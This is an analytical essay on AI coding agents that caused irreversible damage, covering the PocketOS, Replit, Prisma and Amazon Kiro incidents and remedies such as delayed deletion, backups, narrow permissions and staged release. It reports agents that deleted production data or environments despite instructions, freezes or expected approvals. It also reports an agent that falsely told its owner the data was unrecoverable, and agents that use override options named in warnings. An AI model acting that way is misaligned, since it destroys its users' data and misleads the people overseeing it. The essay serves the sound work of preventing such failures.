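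More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Crane then reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Cooper's team restored everything within 30 minutes. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

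The deletion was reversible, but PocketOS went two days without the deleted data because it took that long to find someone who knew it could be recovered. The repair itself took half an hour. Recovering the data also didn't undo the disruption on Saturday. By the time of the recovery, PocketOS had presumably taken new bookings on the old backup, and someone would have had to combine them with the recovered data.

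When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model explaining its actions afterwards may produce a plausible reason instead of the real one. The rule it quoted was also about Git commands, so it didn't strictly cover deleting a volume. Crane's main conclusion is that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard. This doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, because the agent deleted the database despite instructions to avoid destructive actions.

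### Why a revert can't bring back a database

In the online shop, Git holds the function that calculates prices, but the orders are in a database that changes with every sale. If an agent deletes the database, reverting the code won't restore the orders. The shop needs a backup, which contains only the data that existed when it was made. If the shop backs up its data at midnight and the agent deletes the database at six in the evening, the shop loses 18 hours of orders for which it has already charged customers.

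Other effects can't be reversed from a backup. If an agent emails 10,000 customers to say that their orders are cancelled, the shop can send a correction, but some people will already have bought the goods elsewhere. If an overcharge empties a customer's account, a refund returns the money but not the bank's fee. Leaked data can't be made secret again either. In October 2026 an intruder may have read passwords and keys that Railway's customers stored with the company. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) warns customers of the database company Prisma that creating a new password doesn't disable the old one, so they have to replace the old one completely. Even then, they can't retrieve anything the intruder has copied.

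Merged code can cause the same kind of loss. To tidy the shop's database, an agent might open a pull request that removes the column recording which voucher each customer paid with, because nobody seems to use it. If the team merges the change and later reverts it, the revert restores the column but not its data. This is a good reason for Vercel's classifier to treat changes that affect data integrity as high risk, even when they are short.

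The PocketOS deletion didn't go through a pull request, so there was nothing for a classifier to grade, CI to test or a colleague to read. PocketOS could have required two people to review every merge and still lost its database. The case is therefore poor evidence against unreviewed merging, but better evidence that companies can't judge how much freedom an agent has from their merge rules alone.

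### Two other deletions

In July 2025 an agent deleted a database on Replit, a service where people build apps by describing what they want. The app belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. SaaStr says Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but that the biggest problem was Replit's use of a single database for both development and live data. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he did, and The Stack points out that Replit's guide described how to restore a database. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, this was a demo app, so the harm was smaller than at PocketOS. In both cases a working backup existed, but it was of little use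 while the owner believed there was none.

A year later, an agent mistook a live database for a disposable one. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news article, reports that Claude ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command uses a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma's software empties first. Claude gave it the live database's address, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. Unlike Replit's agent, Claude stopped and reported the damage accurately. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) says the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Such incidents have continued. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude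 Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### When removing new code makes things worse

Even when the fault is in the code, a rollback can add to the damage. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a botched release that involved no AI. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market, and a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to certain orders, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

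Knight's staff tried to find the fault while trading continued. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still contained Power Peg, and flagged orders were still arriving, so the seven servers began to malfunction in the same way. In about 45 minutes Knight sent millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212, and no rollback could undo the resulting trades. Courthouse News reports that Knight ended up with an unwanted position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks.

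A rollback is safe only if the old code can handle whatever has changed since the release. Suppose a new version of the online shop starts storing prices in cents instead of dollars. If the team goes back to the old version, a basket stored as 338 will cost $338 instead of $3.38. The team can prevent this by testing the old version with the new data before the release, but there are more combinations to test when agents make more changes in a day.

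The SEC also found that nobody at Knight checked the technician's work and that no written procedure required a check. A second person might well have noticed the skipped server. A simple program that compared the files on all eight servers would also have detected the omission, and it could have run after every release.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Individual cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The best available estimate comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, in which Claude judged 0.8% of tool calls to be irreversible. Claude based each judgement on the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. The researchers give sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. They checked the method against internal data where they could, but for privacy reasons they couldn't inspect the sampled calls.

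Claude also couldn't see the systems that received the calls, and those systems often determine whether an action can be undone. Before the PocketOS incident, a request to delete a Railway volume took effect at once. A few days after the incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to cancel the same request, but the text of the call would not show this difference.

At first sight, 0.8% is still a worrying rate. If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 100 calls is

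1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55%, and a coding agent can easily make 100 calls in one task.

But most irreversible actions do no harm. An agent that emails a customer has usually been told to, and the customer wanted an answer. The 0.8% also covers all kinds of work, including customer service, where an agent may send emails all day. A coding agent mostly reads files, edits them and runs tests, so its rate of irreversible actions could be much lower.

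The calls also aren't independent. Suppose 8% of calls are irreversible for one agent in ten, and none are for the other nine. If all the agents make the same number of calls, 0.8% of all calls are still irreversible. But only about 10% of agents will do something irreversible in 100 calls, because the other 90% never do.

Losses can be very large even when the average is low. Suppose 8,000 of a million calls are irreversible. If 7,999 of those cost a dollar each and one destroys a database worth $5 million, that one call accounts for more than 99% of the damage. Such calls can also be too rare to show up in a study. If one call in ten million destroys a production database, a random sample of a million calls has about a 90% chance of containing none. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure what happens in the riskiest uses. A company deciding what its agents may do should therefore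 care less about the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible than about the worst command each agent could run.

### Which remedies restore reversibility

Delaying deletion is the most direct way to restore the ability to undo it. Railway now applies the 48-hour wait to requests from programs as well as people. It marks the volume, schedules the deletion and emails the owner a link to cancel. A person still has to notice mistakes, but stepping in only when something has gone wrong takes far less work than approving every deletion in advance.

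Two days is plenty of time to notice the loss of a database that a business uses every hour, but perhaps not the loss of an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year. The delay can also confuse people. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, by meirelon, describes a Railway customer who saw deleted volumes still on the list, assumed that the command had failed and kept running it. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command. Railway's delay applies only to deleting a whole volume, not to deleting the data inside it. In the July 2026 case, a similar rule would have kept the volume but still let Prisma empty the tables.

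Backups also protect the contents, if no credential within the agent's reach can delete them. Railway's disaster backups met this condition, but the backups stored inside the volume didn't. Software can make backups automatically, but PocketOS's two days of uncertainty suggest that somebody should practise restoring them. On some plans, Replit now keeps a continuous history of each live database, so a user can restore it to the moment before a deletion. Its ordinary rollback restores only the code and the development database, which prevents a careless rollback from erasing live orders but means that users have to know about two separate procedures.

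Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, so they support the condition of bounded decisions rather than reversibility. If Crane's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent's wrong guess would have produced an error message. Someone has to choose the permissions once, but nobody needs to watch the agent after that.

Separate environments also help, as long as their credentials are separate too. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but an agent working there found a token that also worked in production. Replit now gives its agent's sessions the address of the development database by default. But some useful jobs need production access. An agent meant to repair a live database at three in the morning without waking an engineer has to be able to change that database.

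Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent can't complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. This brings back human review in a different place. It would probably have worked at PocketOS, where nobody wanted to delete anything, but it might not have helped in July, when the developer would have received a request to approve what looked like a harmless comparison.

People also stop checking requests when nearly all of them are fine. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them were evidently still watching. But the PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for someone watching to save it.

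Cursor automates part of this check with a classifier that allows or blocks actions its other rules don't cover, much as Vercel's classifier sorts pull requests. Cursor ran the same test cases repeatedly, because a classifier that allows an action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. The test is sensible, but it can't show that a consistent answer is correct. If the classifier wrongly allowed a command like the one at PocketOS, there would be nothing to revert.

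Removing a dangerous command is more reliable than warning an agent about it. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written for Prisma, blames these incidents on tools rather than agents. Madden says warnings don't work, partly because the error message often names the option that overrides it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database and doesn't need a shadow database, so the July mistake could not happen in the same way. Madden is promoting his company's product, but he admits its main limit, that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database's password.

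None of this helps much with emails, payments or secrets. The shop could hold an agent's emails for an hour, which would give someone time to stop a bad batch. It can't hold a password reset email that long, because the customer is waiting for it. For actions that can't be delayed or undone, the shop can set a limit for the agent, such as $200 in refunds a day, and have a person approve anything above it.

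## Amazon's outages and the return of human sign-off

Crane created a token at PocketOS without knowing how much it could do. Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025, even though it has thousands of engineers and normally requires a second person to approve changes to live systems. Engineers at AWS, its cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to four people quoted in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, for 13 hours in part of mainland China.

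### How Kiro got around the second approver

An environment is the set of servers, settings and permissions that a program runs in. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is often a reasonable repair, since a script can recreate it and no customer is using it. On a live system, customers have to wait until the rebuild is finished. The engineers had given Kiro a problem to fix, and it chose a solution that affected the whole service.

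Employees told Rosner-Uddin that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer in this case had broader permissions than Amazon expected and could change the live system without a second person's approval, so Kiro could too. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but it isn't clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had let Kiro work without asking. Even if the engineer approved it, only one person had considered it.

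Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon is right about access, because a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But an ordinary deployment script does the same thing every time, so an engineer knows what they are allowing when they run it. An agent chooses its actions after it has the permissions, so a role that is safe for the script may be much too broad for the agent.

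Amazon also stresses how small the incident was. It affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. The separation between regions and services contained the incident, although the permissions had failed to prevent it.

Rosner-Uddin's sources described a second outage, involving an older assistant called Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that the outage did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote in its public reply that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the fault affected only internal systems. AWS has published no detailed account that would settle this, and its public list of reports on major outages has no entry for the December incident either.

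After December, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. Because the rule applies to access, it covers changes by both people and AI agents, including commands that never go through a pull request.

### The retail outages and the deleted reference to AI

Amazon's shopping site had worse trouble in early March 2026, with four high-severity incidents in a single week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the longest, on 5 March, customers spent nearly six hours unable to check out, see their account details or look up prices. Amazon said this incident involved an erroneous software deployment.

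Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the technology behind Amazon's site, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly meeting to discuss the outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" whose features included a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

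Somebody removed the reference to AI from the draft before the meeting. Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen the original wording. The change may have been meant to avoid embarrassment or to correct an error. Companies often correct drafts, so the removal alone is weak evidence of what caused the outages.

Amazon says in a detailed published reply that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to its own systems, which let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". It adds that AWS was not involved and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first report.

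Amazon knows far more about these incidents than any reporter does, and its account is specific enough to be embarrassing if false. But the account covers a few outages from one week, while the note described a trend that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025, so they could both be right.

The two accounts agree about blast radius. The note listed it as a feature of the incidents, and Amazon says an error spread further than it should have. Whatever part AI played, changes at Amazon that seemed limited in scope had wider effects.

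In its reply, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools "false". It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed the sign-off rule and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misread a broader measure.

Amazon took at least one broader measure. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the retail business's most important systems. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If these rules applied to all changes, with or without AI, they would be consistent with Amazon's denial. Roytburg also reports that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

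### How one line can stop a whole shop

A short change can have a large blast radius, as in Rewind's example of a 12-line database change. This can happen because many programs read the same setting, services depend on one another, or a company releases a change everywhere at once. These causes can combine, as they would if the online shop had grown into several services that all get their prices from one central service.

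A shared settings file determines how long the other services wait for a price before giving up:

`price_timeout_ms = 2000`

An engineer wants product pages to stop waiting sooner when the price service is stuck, and lowers the timeout in a configuration file from 2000 milliseconds to 200. Product pages still work well because fetching one product's price normally takes 50 milliseconds. But checkout uses the same timeout, and pricing a whole basket with its discounts takes 400 milliseconds, so every checkout now fails. The shop's tests didn't catch this because they use an imitation price service that answers instantly.

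The price service normally receives 1,000 requests a second, 200 of them from checkout, and can handle 1,500. When a checkout request times out, the program tries three more times, so those 200 requests become 800 and the total rises to 1,600. The price service still does the work for requests that checkout has abandoned, so it falls behind. Soon looking up the price of a single product also takes more than 200 milliseconds, and the product pages fail too.

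A reviewer who sees only the changed line would probably approve it. To spot the problem, they would need to know that checkout reads the same file, how long a basket takes to price, and what checkout does after a failure.

Staged release would help even if nobody knew any of this. If the shop gives the new setting to 1% of its servers first, about two checkout requests a second fail and become eight, raising the total to 1,006, which the price service can easily handle. At 1,000 orders an hour, a team that takes 15 minutes to notice the fault and restore the old value would lose two or three orders instead of 250. But the monitoring has to compare those servers with the rest, because a one-percentage-point rise in failed checkouts across the whole shop could look like ordinary variation.

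### When staged release doesn't help

A company may release new code to a few servers at a time but apply changes in settings to all of them at once. For example, if every server rereads the settings file once a minute, a new timeout reaches all of them within a minute of the merge.

Some faults also appear only at full scale. Suppose a new version of the product pages mistakenly requests every price twice. Product pages normally send 800 of the 1,000 requests the price service receives each second, so running the new version on 1% of servers adds only eight. On half the servers it adds 400, and the price service can still handle the total of 1,400. On all of them the total reaches 1,800 and the price service fails. With a staged rollout, the team still knows which change to suspect, but customers are affected before anyone sees a problem.

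Some things also exist only once, so a change to them can't be tried on 1% first. The shop may have a single main database, or one record that tells browsers where to find its website. AWS's largest recent outage started with a shared record of this kind.

Many companies keep data in DynamoDB, an AWS service. Programs find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) traces the outage of 19 and 20 October to a hidden defect in the software that automatically manages DynamoDB's addresses. Resiliency Architect's *AWS N. Virginia Region Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one component drew up plans for the addresses and another applied them, using a single shared plan for the whole region. The defect was a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order, and it erased DynamoDB's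 address for the region.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region describes how the failure spread from DynamoDB through dependent services. DynamoDB's own errors lasted less than three hours, but the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, had connection errors until the following afternoon. The whole event lasted over 14 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* lists Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo among the services disrupted.

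### What it means to blame AI for an outage

The October outage was much worse than anything attributed to Kiro, and its published cause was a defect in conventional automation. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss the mechanism that made it possible. Amazon had large outages long before it had coding agents. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) attributes one to a typo, and *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage* (Soper and Gillum, 2021) reports that an automated program triggered another.

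AI can contribute to an outage by writing faulty code, by taking a harmful action itself, or by giving a person bad advice. Amazon's statement that no AI-written code was involved in the March outages rules out only the first of these. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, although the newsletter Last Week in AWS mocks Amazon for relying on it. Stricter review of AI-written code would not have stopped Kiro's deletion, and might not have stopped the engineer who used the wiki advice if that engineer wrote the change by hand.

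"User error" is also an incomplete explanation. An engineer who follows bad advice has made a mistake, but the advice was part of the cause. If the engineer had opened the wiki directly, they might have noticed an old date at the top of the page, which an AI's answer may not include. Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether they would have made the same mistake anyway.

Comparing failure rates with and without AI would be more useful than arguing about single incidents. Amazon said in February that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has published no figures. The March count is too small to show whether AI raises the risk. If we assume that half of the retail business's changes involved AI, and that one of the week's four incidents did, a count that low would occur 31% of the time even if AI made no difference to the risk. If AI doubled the risk, it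 would still occur 11% of the time.

To find out whether AI makes incidents more likely, Amazon would have to compare incidents per thousand changes with and without AI, on systems of similar importance. It would also need to know which changes involved AI, which is easy to tell when an agent submits a pull request but hard when an engineer asks an assistant a question and then types the command.

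A sign-off rule for "AI-assisted" changes would have the same difficulty. If the label covers every change whose author consulted an AI, it may soon apply to nearly every change. If it covers only code that an agent wrote, it excludes the wiki incident. And if engineers decide for themselves what counts, those in a hurry have a reason not to mention the AI.

### Whether enough senior engineers are left to review

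The case for senior sign-off is that experienced engineers know things that aren't written down. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, or that checkout uses the same timeout as the product pages, while an AI reviewer reading the same wiki would not. But senior engineers can apply that knowledge only if they have time to think about each change, and Amazon has been increasing the number of changes while cutting staff.

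Employees told Rosner-Uddin that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking this closely. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) reports that Amazon also wants 80% of its retail engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and that about 60% had done so by February. Amazon expected at least 25 of these teams to raise their output tenfold during the year, and was pushing others to triple theirs.

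Suppose a team has two senior engineers, who review all changes, and six junior or mid-level engineers, who each submit five AI-assisted changes a week. At half an hour per review, the 30 changes take 15 hours, or 7.5 hours for each senior engineer. If the team triples its output, the 90 changes take 45 hours. If one of the senior engineers then leaves, the other would need more than a full working week to review them all. With only ten hours a week for reviews, that engineer could spend less than seven minutes on each change.

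Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg says that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and neither figure shows how many senior engineers left, so the example may be too gloomy. But several engineers told the Financial Times that the job cuts had left their units with more incidents that needed a rapid response. Those incidents take up the time of the people who would do the reviewing. Amazon denies that the cuts caused more outages.

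Hiring won't quickly fix the shortage of reviewers. Amazon is taking on 11,000 interns and junior staff, and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* that the company needs such people as much as ever. They may become good reviewers in a few years, but under a sign-off rule each would at first add to the changes awaiting review.

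Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human-in-the-loop approval broken because people are inconsistent. This view fits the evidence of cursory approvals at Vercel. Hall also objects that adding approvers lengthens the queue without making anyone better informed. He would have authors submit smaller changes and explain how the team will know if a change is wrong and how to undo it.

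Amazon's latest guidance to its engineers puts more weight on judgement but doesn't retreat from AI. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) writes that AI will be at the centre of software engineering whatever the best practices turn out to be. He calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warns against using them as targets, a problem Amazon had already seen. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reports that employees had been running agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which Amazon shut down in May. Terkowitz still thinks the measures track useful output, and encourages managers to look at both the heaviest and the lightest users of AI on their teams.

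AWS has said that it requires peer review for production access. The retail business's 90-day reset should have ended by about June if it began in March. Amazon maintains that it never introduced a special approval rule for engineers using AI.

Such a rule would probably have been a poor use of senior engineers' time. If a reviewer catches half of all faults like the shop's timeout, the average loss falls from 250 orders to 125. Releasing the setting to 1% of servers first cuts it to two or three, even if nobody reads the change. A staged release doesn't help when a change deletes an environment or alters a region's only address record, and an experienced reviewer is much more useful there. A company short of senior engineers could release changes in stages wherever possible and have those engineers review the few that can't be staged, whether a person or an agent wrote them.
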